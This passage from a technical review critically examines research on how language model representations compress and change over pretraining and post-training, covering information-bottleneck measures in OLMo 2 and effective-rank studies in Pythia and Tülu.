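Conklin's thesis extends the analysis to models trained on general text. It uses soft entropy instead of binning and redefines disentanglement as the mutual information between vector and label divided by the label's entropy. The new definition gives common labels more weight, so these scores are not comparable with those of the parsers.

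Conklin measured five training runs of BERT and five of Pythia 410M. In both models, the vectors first became organised by token and then increasingly by context. In BERT, the change came within the first 100,000 of 2 million steps, after which token disentanglement fell while bigram and trigram disentanglement rose. Both models therefore learned in the same order as the parsers, even though BERT and Pythia have quite different training objectives.

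Compression was less consistent. Pythia's total entropy fell early on, rose as the vectors became organised by token, and then fell again later in training. BERT's entropy fluctuated slightly but had no downward trend. Conklin suggests that BERT's different objective or architecture might be responsible, or that its training was too short. The BERT checkpoints, which are 20,000 steps apart, may also be too widely spaced to show an early fall like Pythia's. Overall compression isn't necessary for greater sensitivity to context, since BERT became more sensitive without it. Conklin and colleagues later found differences within the OLMo 2 family, where the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models compressed information about their input late in training but the 1-billion-parameter model did not.

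The effect of size is also less clear than in the parsers. Across the Pythia models, the entropy of whole vectors rose steadily with model size. Conklin expected this because wider vectors can hold more information, but the fixed temperature used in the thesis could produce a similar trend. Under the approximation behind the later calibration, identical vectors would score about 0.75 at the largest model's width (5,120 numbers) but close to 0 at the smallest model's width (128 numbers).

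When Conklin averaged over 32-dimensional pieces instead, which avoids this problem, entropy no longer rose steadily with model size. It fell again in the largest models, and the 12-billion-parameter model had almost the same entropy as the smallest one. This gives some support to the idea that very wide models compress each part of their vectors more, but the trend is less simple than in the parsers. The trend for context was more consistent, with bigrams and trigrams more disentangled in larger Pythia models. Among BERT models, greater width also increased this disentanglement, while adding layers had no clear effect.

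Conklin also tested whether the measures predict how well the same 25 BERT models perform after further training on a specific task. Total entropy did not significantly predict accuracy on either of the two tasks the thesis examines most closely. The share of entropy explained by tokens correlated at 0.25 with accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, a task for which single words are often enough. The share explained by context predicted accuracy on the sentence-pair task (the correlation of 0.41 given earlier) but not on the positive-or-negative task.

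One would expect this pattern if the shares capture something useful, but the reported p-values are too low. The thesis counts each of the 25 models five times, once for each time it was trained further on the task, and reports p = 0.005 for sentiment and p < 0.001 for sentence pairs. With 25 independent data points, correlations of the same size would have p-values of about 0.23 and 0.04. These figures are only a rough check, because averaging the five scores for each model would remove some random variation and might strengthen the correlations. The link between context and the sentence-pair task may well remain significant in a proper reanalysis, but the sentiment result looks much less secure.

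## Does pretraining compress what a large model represents?

A fall in entropy doesn't show whether a model needed the information it lost. The information bottleneck, a theory of what a good representation should keep, makes that distinction by comparing each representation with both the input and the output. Conklin and colleagues apply it to large language model pretraining and conclude that the models learn an optimal compression of their training data.

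### The information bottleneck

Suppose the input $X$ is the roll of a fair die, and the output $Y$ that we want to predict is whether the roll is odd or even. A representation $Z$ could keep the whole roll, part of it or nothing. Complexity is the information $Z$ has about the roll, $I(X;Z)$, and expressivity is the information it has about the answer, $I(Y;Z)$:

| What $Z$ keeps | Complexity | Expressivity |
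|---|---|---|
| The exact face | 2.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Odd or even | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the roll is above three | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Keeping the exact face costs 1.58 bits more than keeping odd or even, and predicts the answer no better. The best representation under the information bottleneck is the one that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ is the number of bits of complexity that one bit of expressivity is worth. For the die, any $\beta$ above 1 favours keeping odd or even, and any $\beta$ below 1 favours keeping nothing.

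The information plane plots complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical axis. Each checkpoint is a point on this plane, and a training run traces a path across it. The frontier is the highest expressivity possible at each level of complexity. For the die, it climbs diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then stays flat because there is nothing more to learn about the answer. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves that the frontier has this shape whenever the input completely determines the output.

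### Fitting, compression and a dispute

The theory divides neural network training into two phases. In the fitting phase, expressivity rises as the network learns the task. In the longer compression phase, complexity falls as the network discards details of the input that don't help with the task.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, the 2017 study of small networks. Fitting took a few hundred epochs, and the binned estimate of complexity then fell for thousands more. They had designed the task, so they could calculate the true frontier, and the trained layers ended up very close to it. They believed compression was largely responsible for deep networks' ability to handle new data. But when they trained networks on only 5% of the inputs, compression also removed information about the correct answer.

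Saxe and colleagues disputed this account in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. Besides comparing tanh and ReLU networks, they showed that one growing weight is enough to produce both phases. As the input weight of a single tanh neuron grows, the binned information about the input rises, then falls towards 1 bit. They also trained networks on inputs that were partly irrelevant to the task. Information about the irrelevant part fell during fitting, and total information about the input could keep rising.

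Later studies didn't settle the matter. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks whose neurons can take only a limited number of values, to calculate mutual information exactly. Its tanh networks compressed only in their last hidden layer, and the hidden layers of its ReLU networks did not compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* found compression without tanh-like functions, but the amount varied a lot with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the results for networks trained on labelled data as inconsistent. There was no strong reason to expect a large transformer to go through both phases.

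### The path of OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 texts from C4, the broad sample of web pages, through checkpoints of OLMo 2. They estimated complexity and expressivity with soft entropy and averaged both over all layers.

In the simplest version, the input label is the current token and the output label is the next one. In wider versions, the input label is the last two, three or four tokens, and the output label is the same number of following tokens. The model predicts only one token at a time, but the wider versions include later tokens because training also adjusts the current vector to help with predictions at later positions, which can attend to it.

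For the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose at first, then complexity fell while expressivity stayed roughly level. Conklin compared the resulting path to a figure 7 drawn from the bottom up (Bhatia, 2026, *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*). Complexity began to fall roughly when the model's loss on the same kind of text began to flatten.

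With labels of three or four tokens, expressivity fell along with complexity in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because longer inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing, which makes it hard to compress one without the other. In "The boat drifted to the bank", for example, "to the bank" is both the output for "drifted" and the input for "bank".

To summarise a model's position, they divide expressivity by complexity and call the result optimality:

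$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

Conklin and colleagues treat the diagonal line where the two quantities are equal, giving a ratio of 1, as the frontier. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models moved towards this line late in training. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the fitting phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from it.

### Model size or length of training?

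Conklin and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress, and that data of a given complexity may require a model of a certain minimum size. They also tracked SmolLM2 and Pythia models, and these results make size alone a poor explanation. Dividing the training tokens by the nominal number of parameters gives a clearer pattern:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Behaviour late in pretraining |
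|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | about 40 | still expanding |
| OLMo 2 32B | about 200 | compresses and approaches the line |
| Pythia 1.4B | about 200 | compresses |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 600 | compresses and approaches the line |
| OLMo 2 1B | about 4,000 | oscillates and drifts away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | compresses, but doesn't approach the line |

Pythia 1.4B compressed its representations even though it has far fewer than 7 billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happened because it had much less text to compress than OLMo 2 1B. They consider Pythia 6.9B undertrained. So a model may need enough text to reach the compression phase, but not more than it has the capacity to compress.

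This pattern fits all six models, but that is a small sample, and the three families also differ in data and training methods. None of the models has between 1.7 and 6.9 billion parameters, so even if there is a threshold, the results can't show that it is at 7 billion. The two smallest SmolLM2 models also compressed little, but their checkpoints start so late that much of the early change may be missing.

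A better test would be to train models of the same size on different amounts of text, letting the learning rate fall to its final value in each run. An early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B can't replace a short run because its learning-rate schedule was designed for 4 trillion tokens.

### Why the best possible ratio may be below 1

Whether a representation is optimal depends on where the frontier is, and the diagonal line can be the wrong comparison. Suppose someone reports whether the die roll was odd or even but is wrong 10% of the time, and we want to predict that report. The roll has only 0.53 bits of information about the report, so no representation of the roll can have higher expressivity than that. A representation that keeps only whether the roll was odd or even reaches this limit with a complexity of 1 bit.

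Keeping less information slightly raises the ratio of expressivity to complexity, but never above 0.64 bits per bit. Every optimal representation therefore has a ratio between 0.53 and 0.64. These representations would all look wasteful if we judged them by their distance from the diagonal.

Language resembles the unreliable report more than the exact one, because the current token rarely determines the next. In such cases the true frontier curves below the diagonal. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) plots an example for normally distributed variables. The frontier starts with a slope of 0.9 and levels off, so each extra bit of complexity adds less expressivity than the last.

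Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their line is generally looser than the true frontier, and say they use it for simplicity. A model below the line might therefore already be optimal, and its distance from the line could mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is.

They also tried to calculate the real frontier from 300,000 C4 sentences. Their algorithm worked for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and converged to the point where $Z$ contains all the information $X$ has about $Y$. At the largest vocabulary, this point was 0.7 on a normalised scale, while the highest token complexity in any open model was 0.15. They conclude that the models are far from the flat part of the frontier, so the line is a good enough approximation.

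But we can know where the frontier becomes flat without knowing whether it is straight before then. Their calculation also took its probabilities directly from counts. If "estuary" appears once in the sample and "mud" comes next, the calculated probability of "mud" after "estuary" is 1. This makes text look more predictable than it is, which would also make the calculated frontier too straight.

### Why the ratio can exceed 1

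The diagonal isn't always an upper limit either. Conklin and colleagues derive it from the data processing inequality, which states that processing an input can't add information about the output. If $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, then

$$I(Y;Z) \leq I(X;Z)$$

This condition holds if $X$ is all the text up to and including the current token, because the model computes its vector from that text alone. It fails if $X$ is only the current token, because attention also brings in information from earlier tokens.

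Suppose our data contain only two contexts, which occur equally often. "The boat drifted to the" always precedes "shore", and "She opened an account at the" always precedes "bank". The current token is "the" in both contexts, so its entropy is 0, and so is complexity at the token level. If the model's vectors for the two contexts fall into different regions, expressivity is 1 bit. The ratio of expressivity to complexity is then infinite, even without measurement error or unusual model behavior.

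Some of the four-token estimates cross the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from sparse data, which is plausible because four tokens leave out less of the relevant context than one does. But at the token level, where the path looks most like the theory's prediction, a ratio of 1 has no special meaning. A model that made better use of context could reach the line and then cross it.

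Averaging over layers adds to the problem. Voita and colleagues found that information about the current token falls from the lower to the upper layers, while information about the next token rises. The average of such layers could lie on the line even if no individual layer did.

There is a way to measure complexity for the whole context that would restore the inequality. Most long contexts occur only once, but that doesn't matter here, because a given context always produces the same vector. With soft entropy, the entropy that remains when the full context is known is simply the entropy of that one vector's weights. Using the earlier notation, where $q(z)$ is the set of weights for one vector, $\hat p$ is their average and $M$ is the number of vectors, the complexity of a layer is

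$$I(X_{\text{full}};Z) = H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_z H(q(z))$$

This needs no labels and no extra pass through the data. Expressivity would still need labels for the output, but any ratio above 1 would then clearly indicate estimation error.

### How rare sequences can look optimal

The small-sample bias can push the ratio close to 1 even if the vectors are uninformative. Suppose vectors fall into four equally common bins independently of the text, and every three-token label occurs only once. Complexity and expressivity should both be 0, but the estimate for each is the maximum of 2 bits.

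The error is almost the same for inputs and outputs. Except at the edges of a text, every three-token sequence is the input for one position and the output for another, so input and output labels are equally rare. Complexity and expressivity are therefore too high by about the same amount, and their ratio is close to 1.

When there is some real information as well, the error pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the true complexity is 0.10 and the true expressivity is 0.05, a ratio of 0.5. If rare labels add roughly 0.20 to each, the ratio becomes 0.25/0.30, or 0.83.

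A baseline that shuffles the input labels and the output labels among the vectors and recalculates both quantities would measure this error. For rare labels, the shuffled ratio should be close to 1, so vectors with no information about the text would look optimally compressed. Subtracting the shuffled values before dividing would give a more meaningful ratio. Conklin and colleagues don't report this baseline.

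The bias could affect several of their findings. They report that models lie closer to the line with longer labels, and suggest that training favours representations of tokens in context. Rare labels would produce the same pattern. They also plot 75 open models, which all cluster near the line at the three-token level, and take this as evidence that different models converge on a similar structure. We'd expect the bias to produce such a cluster too, although it wouldn't by itself explain why models from different families end up near the same point on the line.

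The changes during training are harder to dismiss, because the text and its labels are the same for every checkpoint of a model, so any change must come from the vectors. But the size of the bias depends on how spread out the vectors are. If they bunch together late in training, the bias shrinks for both inputs and outputs, which may partly explain why complexity and expressivity fall together for longer labels. The comparison between the three sizes of OLMo 2 uses three-token labels, so it also needs the baseline.

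The estimates for up to three tokens begin to settle as the sample grows, but an estimate can change slowly and still be far from the true value. The token-level results are more reliable, since common tokens occur thousands of times in the sample and account for most of the weighted average.

### Has the model forgotten anything?

Even if the fall in token complexity is real, the model's vectors may not have lost information about the input. Token complexity falls if all the vectors bunch together, but also if context spreads the vectors for each token further apart. In the second case, the vectors could contain more information about the whole input than before.

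If the fall in three-token complexity isn't a product of the bias, it shows that the two preceding words can't be the whole explanation. Words further back could still have the same effect. The full-context measure above would help, because it would rise if the vectors became more sensitive to distant text and fall if different contexts moved closer together.

Soft entropy also captures only the coarse arrangement of the vectors. With 100 reference points, the largest possible entropy is 6.6 bits, so the highest token complexity of any open model, 0.15, is about 1 bit per layer. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. A trained model may therefore encode much more information about its input than this measure captures, and finer details could remain even as the measured complexity falls.

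Evidence from finished models suggests that they still represent a lot of detail. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes trained on the residual stream could predict the colours, sizes and materials of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, even when the question was only about the sphere.

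This fits poorly with the idea that a model keeps only what is relevant to its answer. But it isn't obvious what counts as relevant for a general-purpose model. The next question might be about one of the other objects, and predicting text in general requires information that is useful for many such continuations. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the information bottleneck defines optimality for one particular target, and that the right target for a general-purpose language model is still an open question. They didn't study pretraining checkpoints, so their results don't show whether these models retained even more information earlier in training.

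### Do better-compressed models score higher?

Conklin and colleagues also tested whether their measures predict performance. They took 47 open models from six families and compared each measure with the models' combined score on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They estimated complexity and expressivity on C4, not on the benchmark questions, and used token-level labels. The correlations are between the models' ranks:

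| Measure | Correlation with benchmark score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 | < 0.001 |
| Preference information | 0.76 | < 0.001 |

Better models had lower token complexity, but their expressivity was not consistently higher. The ratio of the two predicted performance better than either quantity alone. It also correlated positively with performance for labels of two, three and four tokens. When Conklin and colleagues split the information by context, models with a smaller share for the token itself and larger shares for the preceding words scored higher.

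Larger models usually do better on benchmarks and also have larger context shares, so size could explain part of the correlation. Conklin and colleagues calculated partial correlations that control for the number of parameters, but this can't account for differences in the amount and quality of training data. Because of its training data, a recent model may have both better representations and better scores than an older model of the same size, even if neither causes the other.

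The p-values are also valid only if the 47 models are independent. Models in one family often share training data, vocabulary and design, so ten sizes of one model provide much less evidence than ten unrelated models. If all 47 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.52 would be about 0.27 to 0.70. At the other extreme, if each family counted as one data point, a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither 0.52 nor 0.76 would be significant.

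The right answer is somewhere in between, because models within a family do differ. Calculating the correlations within each family would show whether the ratio distinguishes good models from bad ones or mainly one family from another.

Differences in vocabulary size could also distort comparisons between families. A larger vocabulary has more rare tokens, which add more bias to both complexity and expressivity and push the ratio towards 1. If the stronger families also tended to have larger vocabularies, this bias alone would make the ratio correlate with performance. It can't be the full explanation, because it would also raise complexity, and the better models had lower complexity. Calculating the shuffled-label baseline separately for each vocabulary would help here too.

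### Preference information and instruction following

The strongest correlation is for preference information, which measures how far the vectors for preferred and rejected responses differ. Conklin and colleagues used the Tulu dataset, which contains prompts with two responses, one of which raters preferred. They labelled the vectors "preferred" or "rejected" accordingly and calculated the mutual information between vector and label.

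This helps explain an exception in the benchmark results. The ratio of expressivity to complexity predicted performance on the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, but not on IFEval (r = 0.07, p = 0.63), which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those on word count and formatting. Preference information did predict IFEval scores (r = 0.39, p = 0.004).

Conklin argues in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that post-training changes what the model compresses for, from predicting ordinary internet text to predicting the responses that people prefer. If that is right, we shouldn't expect a measure based on web text to predict how well a model follows instructions.

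Comparisons of models before and after this later training partly support the idea. Llama models consistently had more preference information after the training, while their complexity changed little. Gemma 3 models also consistently gained preference information, but earlier Gemma models showed no consistent pattern.

The preference information measure may capture more than preference. Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct, so a model that can tell right answers from wrong ones may have more preference information for that reason. Differences in length or formatting could also separate preferred from rejected responses. Repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length and format would remove some of these effects, and using pairs of equally correct responses would show how much of the information is specifically about preference.

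It is also unclear what causes the correlation. Training after pretraining could improve both preference information and benchmark scores, and the correlation would then mostly reflect how much of that training each model had received. Comparing only models that have had no training beyond pretraining would remove this possibility.

### Replication and use during training

*Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The conference abstract makes a narrower claim than the full paper, mentioning only that the measures predict performance on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark of expert knowledge. No other group appears to have published a replication of the training paths or the benchmark correlations.

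One other study might look like independent support. Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, plot information planes for language models during further training on specific tasks, and report fitting followed by compression. But their method uses the loss function

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\alpha(t)\,\hat I(X;Z) + (1-\alpha(t))\,\hat I(Z;Y)\big)$$

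where $\hat I$ is an estimate of mutual information and $\alpha(t)$ falls during training. The loss therefore rewards information about the input at first and information about the output later. Since this encourages the very sequence they report, it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces the same phases.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could use the ratio to stop pretraining once a model no longer gets closer to the line, or to choose the best checkpoint from a run. Measuring the ratio takes much less compute than running a full set of benchmarks. They leave testing this use to future work, and their correlations can't replace such a test because the correlations are across finished models, not checkpoints from one run.

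OLMo 2 1B would be a good first model to test. It moved away from the line for much of its training, so following the rule would have ended its training well before 4 trillion tokens. Comparing the benchmark scores of its checkpoints would show whether the model kept improving after that point as its ratio fell.

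## How many dimensions do the representations use over training?

Each vector in OLMo 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers, but the vectors may vary more in some directions than others. If they all lay close to a flat sheet, two numbers per vector would describe them almost as well. Effective rank estimates how many directions the vectors vary in. Unlike complexity and expressivity, it needs no labels, and it doesn't require dividing the space into regions.

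### Effective rank and the decay exponent

To calculate effective rank, we take the vectors for a sample of text, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $F$. With $M$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}F^\top F$$

This matrix records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Its eigenvectors are $d$ perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the vectors along one of them. Dividing the eigenvalues by their total gives each direction's share of the variance, $p_i$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

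$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Researchers often call this score RankMe. If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6. If one direction has all the variance, it is 1. Song and colleagues' effective number of directions, $d_C$, uses squared shares instead. It would be 1.9 for the 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 split, so values from the two formulas aren't comparable.

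A related measure is how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from largest to smallest. In language models they roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the decay exponent. With an exponent of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with an exponent of 2 it has a hundredth. A higher exponent therefore means a lower effective rank.

Effective rank also depends on the width of the model. With an exponent of 1, it would be about 280 for vectors of 2,048 numbers and about 430 for vectors of 4,096. The exponent is the same in both cases, so it is better for comparing models of different widths.

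Neither measure quantifies how much information the vectors carry. If 1,000 tokens were at 1,000 evenly spaced points along a line, each vector would identify its token perfectly, yet the effective rank would be 1. Pure noise of equal strength in every direction would have an effective rank close to the full width of the model.

### Collapse, expansion and contraction

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked both measures during the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The researchers ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept only the last layer's vector for each text's last token. They chose this vector because it can contain information from the whole text and directly determines the next prediction.

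The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank changed direction twice. The rank first dropped quickly, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B still produced repetitive text with little connection to its context. The effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three as the variance spread over more directions. Later, the rank fell again and the decay exponent rose as the variance concentrated in the leading directions.

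Li and colleagues call these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". Here, entropy means the entropy of the variance shares and compression means a fall in effective rank, so both terms differ in meaning from their use in the information plane. The pattern held across datasets, text lengths and sample sizes, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. The phases may repeat, since OLMo 2 7B showed signs of another expansion and contraction late in training.

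In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) provide some independent support for this pattern. They trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and measured the last token's vector at every layer. The effective rank of these vectors rose and then fell, at different times in different groups of layers. They don't report an initial collapse, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, or about 400 million tokens, so they could have missed a short one.

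In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) saw the collapse clearly when they trained a model with the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to forecast series of numbers. When the model started from random weights, its effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. The vectors began almost evenly spread over many directions, so an early collapse may simply result from training replacing random structure with a few useful directions.

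Roger and colleagues averaged over layers and over every position except the first, because the first token's vector can distort the measurement. For the pretrained version of Qwen, the score depended heavily on the input. Before any training on forecasting, the model's effective rank was about 50 on number series and about 165 on text. During that training, the average rank on number series fell to about 27, although it rose in the middle layers.

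Effective rank varies between layers in finished models too. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found that it grows through the early layers of OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models, levels off, and falls towards the final layers. A measured effective rank therefore depends on the layer and the sample of text as well as the model.

### Matching short phrases and answering questions

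To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with simple counts from its training data. They used an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next word from the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the training data. An ordinary n-gram model uses a fixed number of preceding words instead.

For example, to predict the word after "The boat drifted to the", the ∞-gram model first searches for the whole phrase. If the phrase never occurs, the model drops words from the start one at a time, trying "boat drifted to the" and then "drifted to the". If this last phrase occurs 20 times and "shore" follows it eight times, the model gives "shore" a probability of 0.4.

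Li and colleagues did this for the answers to questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For a question $x$ with the answer $y$, they calculated the probability of the whole answer under both models by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Their measure is the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{n-gram matching} = \rho\big(P_{\infty}(y\mid x),\; P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

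The measure is high if the language model gives high and low probabilities to the same answers as the counts do. In 72% of cases, the longest ending that matched the training data had four tokens or fewer.

N-gram matching rose while the effective rank expanded, peaked towards the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply around when matching stopped improving, so most of the gain came while the effective rank was contracting. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

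Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the contraction. The first claim is well supported for Pythia, but the second is less certain, because TriviaQA questions are often only a sentence long, and answering them depends on facts from the training data as well as on the use of distant words. TriviaQA accuracy can also jump even if the probability of the right answer has been growing gradually, because a model gets no credit until its answer is right. A test that varied only the distance to the relevant word would be better evidence.

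N-gram matching can level off without the model forgetting short phrases. If the n-gram counts favour a wrong answer and the model learns the right one, its correlation with the counts falls.

Li and colleagues also correlated effective rank with SciQ accuracy across the checkpoints of each model. The correlations ranged from −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B to −0.89 in Pythia 6.9B, so checkpoints with a lower rank usually scored higher. But accuracy also improved while the rank was rising, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Neighbouring checkpoints also share almost all their training, which makes the very low p-values hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

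### A toy model of the contraction

To explain why training spreads the variance out and then concentrates it again, Li and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a much simpler model. It multiplies each input by a matrix to get a feature vector, multiplies that by a readout matrix $W$ to get a score for each class, and applies a softmax. The classes correspond to the tokens in a vocabulary. As in a language model, some classes are much more common than others, and there are more classes than feature dimensions.

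The features for common classes separated first. The space then expanded as the model became more confident about those classes, which raised the effective rank. Rare classes separated last, and because there were no spare dimensions, the model had to reuse existing directions. The leading direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

They then removed the conditions one at a time:

| Toy model | What happened to the effective rank |
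|---|---|
| Unequal classes, too few dimensions, cross-entropy loss | rose, then fell |
| Equal classes | kept rising |
| Three dimensions for four classes | kept rising |
| Squared-error loss | rose, then levelled off |

Cross-entropy is the usual next-token loss. Squared error penalises the squared difference between the model's output and the target. When some classes were more common than others, the model trained on squared error learned about only the most common ones.

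The third row suggests that having fewer dimensions than tokens isn't quite the right condition for the contraction, because that row has three dimensions and four tokens. Four classes can fit at equal angles in three dimensions, which is the same $d+1$ limit as in neural collapse. The contraction may therefore require more than $d+1$ classes, a condition that any large language model meets.

The mathematics behind the toy model explains part of this. Let $s_i$ be the strength of direction $i$ in the features (a singular value of the feature matrix). If the features and the readout start out balanced, their main directions stay aligned during training, and each strength changes at the rate

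$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, s_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ depends on how well the remaining prediction errors line up with that direction. Strong directions therefore tend to grow faster in absolute terms. At the start of training, $g_i$ scales with the number of examples in the most common class, which is why common classes have so much influence early on.

This alone doesn't produce a contraction. If $g_i$ were the same for every direction, strengths of 4 and 2 might grow to 8 and 4 without changing their shares of the variance. The rank changes only because $g_i$ differs between directions and over time. Li and colleagues rely on simulations for that part of the explanation.

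The derivation also assumes that learning from one example doesn't affect the output for another, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. So the controls show which conditions are necessary for contraction in the toy model, but not what causes it in OLMo 2. Training a small transformer on an artificial language with equally common tokens would be a more direct test.

### The directions with the most variance may matter least

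Effective rank falls when variance becomes concentrated in a few directions. To see how much a model depends on those directions, Li and colleagues removed the directions with the most variance, or kept only those, and tested accuracy on SciQ again:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
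| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Keeping only the top ten directions of OLMo 2 7B's representations reduced its accuracy on SciQ from 0.970 to 0.155, which is below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Removing those ten directions instead made almost no difference. Similarly, Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting GPT-2's dominant dimensions to zero barely changed its predictions.

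Li and colleagues interpret these results as supporting measures that include every direction, such as effective rank. But keeping only ten of 4,096 directions is a harsh test, and a comparison with keeping ten or 50 random directions would be useful. The results also raise a problem for effective rank, because it gives the most weight to the directions that matter least for SciQ.

Suppose 100 directions each have a variance of 1, so the effective rank is 100. If the variance of one direction grows to 99 and the others stay the same, the effective rank drops to about 20. If the model could do without that direction, as the SciQ results suggest, this large contraction would have little effect on its answers. Recalculating the training curves without the top 10 or 50 directions would show whether the rest of the space contracts too.

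### What happens after pretraining

Li and colleagues also tracked effective rank through the three later stages of training for Tülu 3.1, an instruction-following model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

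Effective rank rose throughout the first two stages and fell throughout the third. Li and colleagues liken preference training to contrastive learning, in which image models learn to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Earlier work on those models had also found that the number of directions they use grew.

To see how the fall in the third stage relates to behaviour, they tested the model on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. They used pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

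$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, Tülu did better at pass@16 but worse at pass@256. A hypothetical model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest would score 50% for any $k$, while one that solves every problem 2% of the time would score 28% at pass@16 and 99% at pass@256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made Tülu somewhat less like the second model and more like the first.

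Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search a wider range of solutions. But reinforcement learning can make answers less varied for reasons unrelated to rank, and they did not change the rank separately. They also tested only one sequence of training stages, so the effect of each method could depend on what came before it.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) provides a partial check on other models by comparing three Qwen models before and after post-training, using sequences generated by a process with a hidden state. The effective rank of the later half of the network was 12–19% lower after post-training. It also fell in every controlled run of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model. In some of these runs, information about the hidden state that has no bearing on the next token took up a larger share of the variance than before, and in others it took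 up a smaller share. A fall in rank therefore doesn't show which information's share has grown or shrunk.

The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on the Anthropic-HH conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on new conversations from the same set, but their loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' responses. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH version fell from 14% to 9% with longer pretraining, so the choice of fine-tuning data mattered more for later checkpoints.

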